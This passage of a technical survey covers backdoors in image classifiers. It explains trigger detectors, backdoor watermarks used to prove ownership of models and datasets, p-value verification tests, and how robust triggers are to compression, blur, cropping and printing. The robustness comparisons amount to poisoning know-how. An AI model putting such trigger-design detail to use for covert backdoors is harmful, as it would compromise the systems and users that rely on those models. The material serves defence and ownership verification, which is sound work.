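Recent detectors still tend to assume what the trigger looks like. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues judge that many established methods work against patches that stay the same from image to image but struggle with triggers that vary.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a method designed for a wider range of triggers. TRIM needs only the model's predictions. It divides an incoming image into regions and repaints them one at a time. If repainting a region changes the prediction, TRIM treats that region as suspicious. It then repaints all the suspicious regions together. TRIM exempts very large regions because they usually contain the main object or the background.

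TRIM reduced the ASR to 1.16% at best, and its highest benign accuracy was 87.87%, though the two figures may come from different tests. The method suits patches because repainting one region can remove a patch completely. If a perturbation covers the whole picture, most of it remains after any single repainting. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested blended triggers, but the best overall figure doesn't show whether TRIM handles them as well as patches.

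Trigger reconstruction has also improved for some models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines versions of CLIP that users have adapted by training a short prompt instead of the whole model. For each class, it reconstructs a possible trigger from images unlike those the model normally handles. The probability that it rated a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one was 0.973, where guessing would give 0.5. Neural Cleanse, which did well on small image classifiers, scored 0.495 in the same comparison, no better than guessing.

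The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, covers a broader series of tests. In five image-classification rounds between 2020 and 2022, the best reconstruction methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the same kind of scale. According to the report, reconstruction is effective on more than half of the programme's datasets, but it assumes a consistent trigger that is small in the network's features. Such a trigger need not be small in the image. A faint wave over the whole picture could qualify if the network turns it into one compact signal.

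These results can't be ranked against each other, because TRIM cleans individual images while CLIP-Inspector and the TrojAI methods judge whole models. Tajalli and colleagues compared defences more directly by running ten of them against their collection of attacks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, then allowing for differences in dataset and original ASR. The performance of methods that reconstruct a trigger was most closely related to the change in the image, that of poisoned-sample detectors to the separation inside the network, and that of repair methods to traces in the weights. No single measure predicted an attack's success against all ten defences. The researchers caution that a trigger which escapes one defence may still leave traces another could find.

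How far an attack's poisoned images stand apart also depends on the type of network. Two convolutional networks ranked the attacks similarly on this measure (+0.73, where +1 is perfect agreement), but agreement between one of them and a vision transformer was only +0.35. Part of that difference came from failed backdoors, which leave little trace, such as BppAttack, whose ASR on the transformer was only 3.5%.

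## How triggers serve as ownership watermarks

Detecting a backdoor is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger. An owner who plants a backdoor as a watermark knows its trigger, and can run a suspect model on images containing it and check the outputs.

### A secret response in a model

A company that sells a trained network may later need to show that a rival's product is a copy of it. For this purpose, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained a network to give secret labels to 100 abstract pictures. They chose each label, such as "automobile", at random and mixed two of the pictures into every batch of training images. The whole picture is the trigger, rather than a pattern added to an ordinary photograph. On CIFAR-10, the marked network gave the secret label for all 100 pictures, while an unmarked network did so for 7. Benign accuracy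 was 93.8% with the mark and 93.4% without it.

The unmarked network scores low because the labels are random. Whichever of ten classes a model assigns to an abstract picture, a random label has a one in ten chance of matching it. A model that never saw the secret set should therefore match about 10 of the 100 labels, or about one if there are a hundred classes, which is what Adi and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. The probability of a ten-class model matching even 30 of the 100 labels by chance is only about 2 in 100 million, so a watermark can still be good evidence when the model no longer gives most of the secret labels.

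A thief may train the copy further, which can weaken the watermark. Adi and colleagues tested four kinds of retraining, and networks that had learned the secret answers from the start of training kept most of them through all four. Networks that learned them only at the end lost many when the output layer was replaced and every layer was retrained.

Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed a similar scheme with three kinds of secret image: ordinary images with added content, images unrelated to the task, and ordinary images with fixed noise. The added content works like a patch trigger and the noise like a perturbation trigger. Visual stealth matters little to a model owner, because outsiders never see the training set. Only the operator of the suspect model sees the images, when the owner submits them as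 queries.

### A mark in a published dataset

Many public datasets may be used for research but not commercially, and their owners cannot see what a company trains its models on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, suggested planting a changed-label backdoor in such a dataset before publication, so that owners could identify networks trained on it.

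*Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) writes such a scheme as two algorithms:

$$\text{Embed}(D,t,\hat y,\lambda)\to D_p,\qquad \text{Verify}(f,t,\hat y)\to\{0,1\}$$

Embed takes a dataset D, a trigger t, a target label ŷ and a poisoning rate λ, and returns the marked dataset. Verify takes a suspect model f, the trigger and the label, and returns 1 if the model shows the backdoor.

Unlike a model owner, a dataset owner can add a watermark only by changing the data, and anyone can inspect the published images. Dataset watermarking has nevertheless spread beyond labelled photographs. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes versions for text, audio and three-dimensional point clouds. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) applies it to contrastive learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled images by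 comparing them.

### From answers to a p-value

*Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's outputs, so it also works on a model behind an online service.

1. The owner picks m ordinary images at random, none of them from the target class.
2. The owner makes a copy of each image and adds the trigger to it.
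3. The owner sends both versions to the model and records the probability it gives to the target label.
4. A paired t-test compares the two sets of probabilities.

If the trigger raises the target label's probability by d̄ on average, and s is the standard deviation of these rises, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d-\tau}{s/\sqrt m}$$

The margin τ, which Li, Zhu and colleagues set to 0.2, allows for a small effect of the trigger on innocent models. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true average rise were only τ. A very small p-value is evidence that the model learned the backdoor.

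When the service returns only labels, the owner can count them instead. Suppose unrelated models give the target label to 10% of marked images. The owner sends 50 marked images to the suspect model, and 20 come back with the target label. If the answers are independent, the probability of 20 or more from an unrelated model is

$$\sum_{k=20}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{50-k}\approx 2.4\times10^{-8}$$

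or about 2 in 100 million. The ASR in this example is only 40%. An attacker would find that poor, because the trigger fails more often than it works and the attacker usually needs one particular image to succeed. The owner needs only a clear difference over many images, and can therefore make do with a fainter trigger or a lower poisoning rate.

A mark with a 40% ASR averages 20 hits in 50 queries and gives at least 15 in about 95% of such tests. Even 15 hits have a p-value of 7 in 100,000. Weaker marks need more queries. With an ASR of 20%, the owner might expect 40 hits in 200 queries, for a p-value of about 2 in 100,000.

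Li, Zhu and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their t-test. If W is the ASR and an unmarked image never gets the target label with a probability above β, the test succeeds when

$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(W-\beta-\tau)-t_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{W-W^2}>0$$

where α is the significance level and t₁₋α the matching cut-off of the t-distribution. For 100 image pairs, β = 0.1, τ = 0.2 and a 1% significance level, W has to exceed about 42%. Without the margin, just under 20% would do. After they retrained a marked ImageNet model on unmarked images, its ASR was still above 60%, which leaves some room.

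The label-only test by Li, Zhu and colleagues was much less decisive. For one trigger on ImageNet, several p-values lay between 0.014 and 0.018. The method uses a Wilcoxon test, which ranks values by size, and seems to treat class numbers as quantities. For this reason, they recommend choosing a target label near the middle of the numbered list. Counting hits, as in the example, avoids the problem.

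### Measuring the rate for unrelated models

The 10% in the example is an assumption that the owner has to replace with a measurement, because having ten classes does not guarantee that rate. An accurate model that ignores the trigger gives the target label to almost no images from other classes, but a model that happens to respond to the pattern may give it to far more than a tenth of them. If the true rate for unrelated models were 25%, the probability of at least 20 hits in 50 would be 1.4%. At 30%, it would be 8.5%, which is too high to support an accusation.

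Optimised triggers carry the greatest risk of false accusations, because the search usually looks for patterns that already affect a network, like the distillation trigger in *BackWeak* that worked even on a clean model. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder case. When unmarked models were shown triggered ImageNet pictures, the probability of the correct label fell by 2.4 percentage points with a patch and by 13.6 with triggers optimised for each image. The paper's test had a margin of 25 points, so it flagged none of these models. Without a margin, the 13.6-point drop would have been statistically significant given enough queries, even though the models were unmarked.

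*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that blended a pattern of random noise into images as a mark. The trained model was more confident about images with the pattern in about 90% of cases. But any other random noise of this type also raised its confidence, so the result couldn't show that the model had been trained on that particular mark.

An ownership test that starts from the wrong assumption can produce a tiny p-value even for a model that never saw the marked data. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) adapted a backdoor trigger to mark CIFAR-10 for encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and tested whether marked images had more similar representations than unmarked ones. The p-value was 10⁻³¹⁷ for an encoder trained on the marked data, but it was also 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴⁹ for encoders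 that had never seen that data, depending on what they were trained on. Adding the same pattern to a set of pictures probably makes their representations more similar in almost any encoder, so using this test would lead to false accusations against innocent developers, backed by very small p-values.

An owner can check for false alarms by running exactly the same queries on many unrelated models, including ones with other architectures and training data. *DeepTracer* (2025), a scheme for marking models, did this and set its threshold for the secret response at 20%. Unmarked models trained on similar or identical data gave that response at most 1% of the time, and models carrying similar kinds of marks gave it less than 8% of the time. If none of n unrelated models triggers a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so an owner needs to test about 300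 models to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

The models and data in this check also have to resemble the real case. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) tested seven watermarks for generated text, with detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. The average rates on ordinary web text were between 1.00% and 1.12%, but one detector flagged 34% of unmarked code. Another, KGW, averaged 1.13% on code, but 24% of its possible secret keys had a rate above 1.5%. A method can therefore have an acceptable average error rate even when the rate for one owner's key, or trigger, is too high. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports a similar fault in STAMP, a test for whether a language model was trained on certain data. STAMP wrongly flags models that weren't trained on the data more often than its stated rate.

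### Visible and faint marks compared

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the same patterns at full opacity and at 20%, with 5% of the training images marked. On CIFAR-10, reducing the opacity of a 3 × 3 white square lowered its attack success rate from 97.5% to 85.0% on one network and from 96.8% to 77.7% on another. On traffic signs, the same change raised the rate from 79.4% to 86.9% and from 74.0% to 84.6%. The ownership test succeeded in all 100 repetitions for every combination, even though it required the trigger to raise the target label's probability by more than 0.5.

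An owner can't rely on getting 85% at this opacity, since Lin and colleagues' patch failed at the same opacity and poisoning rate. The owner can check whether the mark is above the threshold by training a network on the marked dataset before publishing the data.

In the later study, Li, Zhu and colleagues marked 10% of the images with a line or a cross. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, with 100 image pairs per test.

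| Dataset and pattern | ASR, full opacity | ASR, 20% opacity | p-value, full opacity | p-value, 20% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, line | 99.7% | 94.9% | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| CIFAR-10, cross | 100% | 99.99% | 10⁻¹³² | 10⁻¹⁰³ |
| ImageNet (200 classes), line | 95.9% | 82.8% | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 10⁻²³ |
| ImageNet (200 classes), cross | 99.7% | 90.8% | 10⁻¹¹⁴ | 10⁻⁴¹ |

The faint marks gave weaker evidence in every row, but still far more than an ownership dispute would need. The faint cross on ImageNet had a p-value of 10⁻¹² with only 20 pairs. Every p-value was 1 for models without the mark and for marked models tested with a different trigger.

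The most extreme p-values should not be taken literally, because uncertainty about how unrelated models behave is a much larger source of error than chance in the choice of images. In the counting test with a 10% rate for unrelated models, the lowest possible p-value for 100 queries is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, when all 100 are hits. The t-test gives lower values because a marked model answers almost identically every time, which makes s very small.

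Other kinds of faint mark work less well on larger image sets. The next table combines results from Li, Bai and colleagues with those from *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023). The poisoning rate was 10%, except that the corner mark with true labels could be added only to images in the target class, which made up 2% of the ImageNet images. The figures from Li, Bai and colleagues count only test images that the model classified correctly without the mark.

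| Mark | CIFAR-10 (Li, Bai and colleagues) | ImageNet, 50 classes (Li, Bai and colleagues) | Tiny-ImageNet (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 100% | 85.4% | 99.97% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 95.3% | 73.2% | 96.1% |
| Corner mark, true labels | 95.8% | 2.8% | 41.8% |
| Optimised, true labels (*Sleeper Agent*) | 54.5% | 2.3% | 87.4% |

Most of the ImageNet percentages are consistent with a test on about 40 images (35 of 41 for the blended patch, 30 of 41 for the warp), so the difference between these two marks could be due to chance. The true-label marks failed by too wide a margin for chance to explain. *Sleeper Agent*'s success on Tiny-ImageNet suggests that how well true-label marks work depends heavily on the dataset and set-up.

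Both studies considered only marks that an owner can add through the data. A dataset owner can therefore use a warp, although Nguyen and Tran designed theirs for someone who controls the training. However, the warp would make honest users' models less accurate. On the ImageNet images, benign accuracy was 67.3% without a mark, 65.6% with the patch and 62.6% with the warp.

### False claims of ownership

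The Verify algorithm takes a model, a trigger and a label, and its output doesn't identify the owner or show when the owner chose the trigger. A dishonest claimant could therefore look for images that a rival's model already labels oddly and present them as a watermark.

Adi and colleagues prevent this with cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Before any dispute, the owner publishes a sealed version of each secret picture and its label, with a reliable date. Nobody can read the contents until the owner reveals them, and the owner cannot change them in the meantime. The date also helps if a thief trains a second watermark into a stolen copy. The copy may then respond to both sets of pictures, but the original owner's commitment has the earlier date.

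Once the owner reveals the trigger images to prove ownership, a thief could train the model to stop responding to them. Adi and colleagues suggest preparing several sets of images and revealing one per dispute, or using a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a judge without disclosing the images.

Dated evidence can still be false, because a claimant can prepare it in advance. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) showed how to do this with adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a network. Many of these images also mislead networks their maker has never seen. The false claims always succeeded against the schemes that followed the general procedure studied, and they also worked against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in model fingerprints, which identify a model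 by its existing responses instead of an added mark, and proposed a version designed to resist such claims.

False evidence of this kind works because it affects unrelated models, so the check for false positives should expose much of it. A judge could run the claimant's pictures on independent models and reject any that produce the claimed answers there too. For a model watermark, a neutral party could also draw the labels at random before training, so that the claimant couldn't pick labels to suit the pictures. An unrelated ten-class model would then match about one label in ten, however carefully the claimant chose the pictures. Neither check is complete, and Liu and Zhang argue that for schemes of this general type, preventing false claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples that transfer between models, which remains unsolved.

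### A working backdoor in honest users' models

A dataset watermark also affects people who use the dataset with permission. Their models learn the backdoor, and anyone who discovers the trigger can make those models return the target label. A visible patch on thousands of published images is fairly easy to find, and a public ownership dispute might reveal a fainter mark.

Li, Bai and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, and *HoneyImage* (2025) repeats it. *HoneyImage* also considers an alternative, membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether it was trained on particular images. This method needs no mark, but *HoneyImage* judges it too unreliable for proving ownership.

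Li, Bai and colleagues addressed their own objection by giving the marked images random labels instead of a single target label. A network trained with this untargeted mark misclassifies triggered images, but nobody can choose which wrong label it gives. They used entropy to measure how widely the wrong labels were spread, with 0 meaning that every image of a class gets the same label. On CIFAR-10, entropy was 0 for an ordinary patch and 2.25 for the untargeted mark, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes if they used natural logarithms.

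To verify ownership, the owner tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label. This test gave p-values of 10⁻³⁶ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁻¹⁰ on ImageNet. A version of the watermark that keeps the true labels gave 10⁻¹⁴ on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 on ImageNet. Making the errors random reduces the harm of the backdoor but doesn't remove it, since a car that mistakes a stop sign for a random other sign is still dangerous.

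In their paper on domain watermarks, Guo and colleagues argue that no backdoor mark can be harmless, because it always relies on the model making mistakes. They measured harm as the share of verification images that a marked model gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, this share was 100% for a patch, 97% for a warp and 85% for the untargeted mark with changed labels.

Their alternative makes the marked model correctly classify images that other models get wrong. They first train a generator to redraw images in a style that ordinary classifiers misclassify, while trying to preserve what the images show. They then slightly alter a tenth of the training images, keeping the true labels, so that a network trained on them learns to classify the redrawn style as well. The redrawn images look clearly different from the originals, so the owner keeps them for verification and publishes only the slightly altered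 ones.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn images classified correctly, marked model | 90.5% | 58.1% |
| Redrawn images classified correctly, unmarked model | 13% | 6% |
| Ordinary images classified correctly, marked model | 90.9% | 59.1% |
| p-value for the marked model | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

The marked models handled the redrawn images almost as well as ordinary ones, so the 58.1% is about as high as it could be. Someone who discovers this mark gains very little, because the redrawn style does not make the model perform worse.

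The method has its own weaknesses. The changes to the published images can reach 16 levels out of 255, and Guo and colleagues describe them as visually indistinguishable based on example pictures. The evidence also depends on other models misclassifying images in the redrawn style. A model trained on a much wider range of pictures might classify these images correctly without having seen the dataset, so the owner would need to include such models among the unrelated ones.

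Radioactive data, an earlier method by Sablayrolles and colleagues, marks images without using wrong labels or a trigger that sends other images to a chosen class. For each class, they draw a random direction u in a network's feature space, the internal representation just before the final layer. They slightly alter images of that class so that their features shift along u. The altered images have a PSNR of 42 dB, about the same as FTrojan's. A network trained on these images learns final-layer weights w that point slightly towards u.

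The owner measures the cosine of the angle between u and w. For a model that never saw the marked images, u is a random direction, so with d features the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d. In a network with 512 features, the standard deviation is about 0.044, and a cosine of 0.2 or more has a probability below 3 in a million. The owner then combines the p-values from all the classes. As with Adi and colleagues' random labels, the owner can calculate how often an innocent model would pass the test, because the owner drew u at random. Two ordinary pretrained networks gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, neither of them significant.

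On the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, marking 1% of the images gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and marking 2% gave about 10⁻¹³. Marking 1% hardly changed the network's accuracy.

Reading the weights requires a copy of the model, which a company under suspicion is unlikely to hand over. Sablayrolles and colleagues' simplest test without the weights checks whether the model has a lower loss on marked images than on unmarked ones, but it worked only when at least about 20% of the training set was marked. To get around this limit, they trained a second network to imitate the suspect model's outputs and examined that network's weights instead. This gave a p-value just under 10⁻³ with 2% of the original data marked, but it requires the suspect model's full list of probabilities for each of many images, far more than the 50 labels used in the counting test.

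## Choosing a watermark that survives image processing

An owner's verification test works only if the suspect network learned the mark, but users often compress, resize, crop and flip the images before training on them. The marked images that the owner later sends as queries may be processed similarly before they reach the model. The mark may therefore have to survive processing twice, although the owner can make it stronger in the queries.

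### JPEG compression

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. The software separates brightness from colour and usually halves the width and height of the two colour channels. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and takes the DCT of each block, in the same form that Zeng and colleagues used for their detector. Finally, it rounds every coefficient c to a multiple of a step size q:

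$$\hat c=q\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{c}{q}\right)$$

JPEG compression rounds each frequency coefficient to a multiple of a step, so any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. The step depends on the frequency, the channel and a quality setting from 1 to 100. With the standard tables at quality 75, the brightness steps are between 5 and 8 for the lowest frequencies and about 50 for the highest. In the colour channels, the step is 50 for 51 of the 64 coefficients.

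These steps explain why light compression cut FTrojan's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.8% to 9.4%. Each of its two waves changes a typical colour value by 30/32 ≈ 0.94 levels. Halving the colour resolution removes almost all of the finer wave and leaves about 0.5 levels of the other. In a block of 64 values, that gives a coefficient of roughly 0.5 × √64 = 4. Even at quality 90, the quantisation step for that coefficient is 20, so JPEG rounds the wave to zero wherever the picture has no fine colour detail of its own.

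Rounding does less damage to a watermark where the picture's own coefficients are large and varied. Suppose the rounding step is 20 and the mark adds 4 to a coefficient that varies widely from block to block. The mark pushes about one coefficient in five over a rounding boundary, and each of these rises by 20, so the average change is still 4. Photographs have large, varied coefficients for slow changes in brightness, but their fine colour coefficients are mostly close to zero, so rounding removes faint colour detail first.

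A patch is far too intense for rounding to remove. If it raises 16 pixels in one block by 128 levels, the change to that block's coefficients has a combined size of 128 × √16 = 512. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested a square trigger at 70% opacity on a face-recognition network trained to recognize 2,622 people. The ASR was close to 90%, and saving the test images as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered it by only 0.68 percentage points.

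Designers of copyright watermarks faced the same problem in the 1990s. In *Method and system for inserting a spread spectrum watermark into multimedia data*, a patent first filed in 1995, Cox, Kilian and Shamoon (2006) argue that a watermark belongs in the parts of the spectrum that matter most to the picture, because removing those parts would spoil the picture. They report that their watermark survived JPEG compression at quality 5, compared with about 50 for a rival that used middle frequencies. Their detector had the original image for comparison, which a classifier never has.

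A watermark that survives stronger compression has to alter the image more. The mark in *Optimal Differential Energy Watermarking* (Langelaar and Lagendijk, 2001) has a setting for the lowest JPEG quality it must withstand. The lower this quality, the more middle- and high-frequency coefficients the method has to delete from the image. A dataset owner should likewise decide how much compression to expect before choosing a mark.

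### Blur and noise removal

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it weakens fine waves and softens the edges of a patch. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* compares the attack success rate (ASR) of four triggers after different filters, apparently on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show triggers found by the same kind of search, the first limited to low frequencies and the second free to use the whole spectrum.

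| Filter | Patch | FTrojan | Optimised, low frequencies | Optimised, all frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3 | 15.1% | 6.5% | 98.5% | 7.8% |
| Gaussian blur, 5 × 5 | 6.9% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| Wiener filter, 3 × 3 | 96.0% | 10.5% | 98.2% | 6.9% |
| Wiener filter, 5 × 5 | 90.8% | 5.3% | 95.7% | 3.7% |
| BM3D, gentle setting | 98.4% | 15.8% | 99.1% | 13.6% |

The low-frequency trigger survived because its frequencies were low. Without the frequency restriction, the search produced a trigger about as fragile as FTrojan's. The patch failed only after the Gaussian blur. A Wiener filter smooths flat areas more than busy ones, and BM3D removes weak detail that similar parts of the picture don't share. Both tend to keep strong edges and remove faint ripples as noise.

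Blurring also reduces the model's benign accuracy, which was between 66% and 72% after the 3 × 3 Gaussian blur, compared with 87% to 88% after gentle BM3D filtering. Wang and colleagues, who designed FTrojan, filtered the training images too, and a blur of the same size still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 17.4 points. Few people would accept that loss, so an owner of 32-pixel images need not worry much about blur. On a 224-pixel photograph, a 3 × 3 blur covers a much smaller part of the scene and probably harms the model less, so a watermark for images of that size should be designed to survive it.

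Networks can have trouble learning low-frequency triggers, so low frequencies are not always the best choice. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) found that higher frequencies were easier to learn but easier to filter out, while lower ones needed a larger change, which could become visible. The paper's trigger was a compromise, and its attack success rate was 86% after Gaussian blur, 79% after plain averaging and 89% after a median filter.

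Wang and colleagues gave a similar reason for combining a middle and a high frequency in FTrojan. On their 224-pixel ImageNet photographs, however, the attack did not need the fragile high-frequency wave. The middle-frequency wave alone had an ASR of 99.75%, compared with 99.38% for both together.

### Cropping, flipping and training augmentation

Patches withstand compression well but can fail when they move. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* found that a shift of two or three pixels more than halved the ASR. The paper also tested changes in brightness, using a network that had learned a small square whose brighter pixels had the value 128. Darkening those pixels in the test images cut the ASR sharply, while brightening them had no effect. Lin and colleagues later found the same asymmetry with opacity.

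The researchers then either flipped each whole test image from left to right, or shrank it by a few pixels and placed it at a random position in a black frame of the original size. The table gives the ASR for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Unprocessed | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| Patch at 20% opacity | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
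| Symmetrical faint mark, true labels | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |
| Patch, randomly moved in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The symmetrical mark survived flipping because its mirror image is the same. The ASR of an optimised perturbation spread over the picture fell from 100% to 0.7% after a flip and to 6.2% after shrinking by 4 pixels. Changes that left the trigger in place had little effect on the ASR. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels cut benign accuracy to 36%, but the patch still had an ASR of 100%. Changes in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation never lowered the ASR of any tested trigger below 92%.

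Much of the fragility comes from the order of the steps. In these experiments, the trigger was added after the random crops, so the network saw the patch in the same place every time. A dataset owner adds the mark before publication, and users' random crops and flips then move it during training. This should have much the same effect as the random movement in the last row of the table, which made the patch tolerant of all three kinds of processing.

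A network trained with shrinking of up to 4 pixels stopped responding to the mark when the researchers shrank the test images further. Variation in training also makes the mark harder to learn from a few examples. When the poisoned images kept their true labels, random movement in training lowered the ASR on unprocessed images from 95.6% to 86.0% on one network. The researchers attribute this drop partly to the small number of poisoned images.

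Training on large photographs usually involves much rougher cropping. A common method cuts out a random part covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarges it to 224 × 224 pixels. Almost every crop misses a small patch in the extreme corner. If the crops are square, about nine in ten include a small patch at the centre. A wave over the whole picture appears in every crop, but its scale varies. A crop with a quarter of the picture's area makes the wave twice as long.

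Pasquini and Böhme found some further evidence for a central position. Their square worked better on faces when they moved it towards the middle of the picture, though a second network, which estimated age, showed no such advantage. Covering the inner or upper-left part of the square weakened it more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere, so a patch's effect doesn't always fall in proportion to the area covered.

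Owners can choose a wave that stays the same when the image is flipped. In a block of N pixels, reversing a row multiplies the DCT wave with index k by (−1)ᵏ, so a wave with an even index doesn't change. FTrojan uses indices 15 and 31, which are both odd, so a flip swaps its light and dark stripes. A network trained with random flips then has to learn two opposite patterns.

### Printing and photography

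Photographing a picture changes its size, angle, focus and colours at the same time. In their work on visible objects as triggers, Wang and colleagues printed 224-pixel images containing triggers and photographed the prints. The patch failures described earlier are among their results on pictures of dogs and food, with 5% of the training images poisoned.

| Trigger | Dogs, digital | Dogs, printed | Food, digital | Food, printed |
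|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.6% | 0% | 99.6% | 6.7% |
| Blend | 97.3% | 26.2% | 93.5% | 33.3% |
| SIG | 83.6% | 9.5% | 95.3% | 33.3% |
| ISSBA | 99.4% | 0% | 96.1% | 6.7% |
| WaNet | 99.6% | 76.2% | 34.9% | 20.0% |
| Realistic added object | 95.7% | 97.6% | 93.9% | 93.3% |

The percentages for the prints are consistent with samples of only 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures, so differences of ten points mean little. WaNet's 76.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because that model classified only a third of the clean printed dogs correctly. The added objects, a red flower and nuts, are the clear exception. A generative model had drawn them in different sizes, positions and lighting, so the network could not rely on one exact set of pixels.

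Real objects worked less well as triggers than printed pictures of added ones. In photographs of scenes containing real flowers, harnesses, nuts or strawberries, the ASR was 59% to 68% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 81% to 100% at 30%.

Pasquini and Böhme had much better results with a printed patch. Eight volunteers held a printed copy of the square beside their faces in front of a webcam, and a frame on the screen showed them where to put it. The ASR was similar to that of the digital square, although the network was generally less confident. A patch can therefore still work after printing if its size and position stay the same.

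Software that aligns the picture can replace the frame on the screen. In Wang and colleagues' face-verification test, which aligned every face, printing lowered ISSBA's success rate only from 89.1% to 78.2%. But two triggers that hardly worked still scored about 48% in the same test, so ISSBA's trigger may account for much less than the full 78.2%.

Most dataset owners don't need a watermark that survives printing, because they can send image files to the suspect model. They need one only if the model's input comes directly from a camera.

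### Why a faint mark gains from a larger image

Cox and colleagues borrowed their method from spread-spectrum radio, which spreads a message so thinly over many frequencies that it is hard to notice on any one of them. A receiver that has the pattern can add up the weak pieces to recover the message.

Suppose a mark raises or lowers each of n pixels by a levels, following a random pattern w of +1s and −1s. The reader multiplies each pixel of the marked picture, measured from the average brightness, by the matching sign and adds up the results:

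$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(x_i+a\,w_i)=na+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,x_i$$

The mark contributes na, because every sign multiplied by itself is 1. The picture's own contributions are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel. If pixels typically vary by σ, what remains of them has a typical size of σ√n. The mark therefore stands out by a factor of

$$\frac{na}{\sigma\sqrt n}=\frac{a\sqrt n}{\sigma}$$

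In a square image, √n is the width in pixels. With a = 1 level and σ = 30, the factor is about 1.1 for an image 32 pixels wide, which is too small to be useful, and 7.5 for an image 224 pixels wide, which is very strong evidence.

Enlarging the image raises the PSNR of a fixed-size patch but doesn't make the patch easier to read. If the patch changes 16 pixels by 128 levels, the same formula gives 128 × √16 / 30 ≈ 17 at either width. The spread mark becomes easier to read in a larger image while its PSNR stays the same, so the owner can make it fainter.

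The patented method uses 1,000 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It takes the largest DCT coefficients of the picture, leaves out the average brightness, and multiplies each by 1 + αw, where α is a small constant. Large coefficients therefore change more than small ones. To read the mark, the owner subtracts the original image, recovers a damaged copy w* of the numbers, and calculates

$$\text{sim}(w,w^*)=\frac{w\cdot w^*}{\sqrt{w^*\cdot w^*}}$$

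For an image unrelated to the mark, this score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the probability of a score above 5 is about 3 in 10 million. Cox and colleagues tested one marked picture for 100 random marks, and only the right one gave a strong response. They also note that using four times as many coefficients halves the change each one needs.

The calculation assumes that the reader has lined up the pattern with the picture. If a random pattern is off by even one pixel, its signs no longer match and the total falls to about zero. Cox and colleagues could undo a shift or a rotation by matching points in the damaged picture with points in the original.

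It also assumes that each new pixel adds new information. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, which does no harm when the pattern's signs are random but matters when the pattern is smooth. For a wave with six cycles across the picture, doubling the resolution doubles the number of pixels in every stripe, but also in the picture's own light and dark areas, so the wave stands out no better. Only a pattern with detail on the scale of a few pixels gains from a larger image, and compression removes such detail if it is too fine. Middle frequencies are a compromise between gaining from image size and surviving compression.

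The last assumption, that the reader knows the pattern, fits a classifier only loosely, because a classifier has to discover the pattern from labelled examples. Its filters are a few pixels wide, so they can learn a small repeating tile and respond to it anywhere in the picture, and later layers can combine the responses. A typical network has no easy way to store 50,000 random signs. A repeated tile is therefore probably a better dataset mark than Cox and colleagues' random numbers.

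Published results do not yet show that classifiers can detect weaker triggers in higher-resolution images. FTrojan repeats its 32-pixel pattern 49 times in a 224-pixel image, so an ideal detector could recognize a change seven times smaller than in a 32-pixel image. Wang and colleagues instead made the change larger, but partly to help the trigger withstand filters, so the network might have detected the trigger without the increase.

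### Watermarks in AI-generated images

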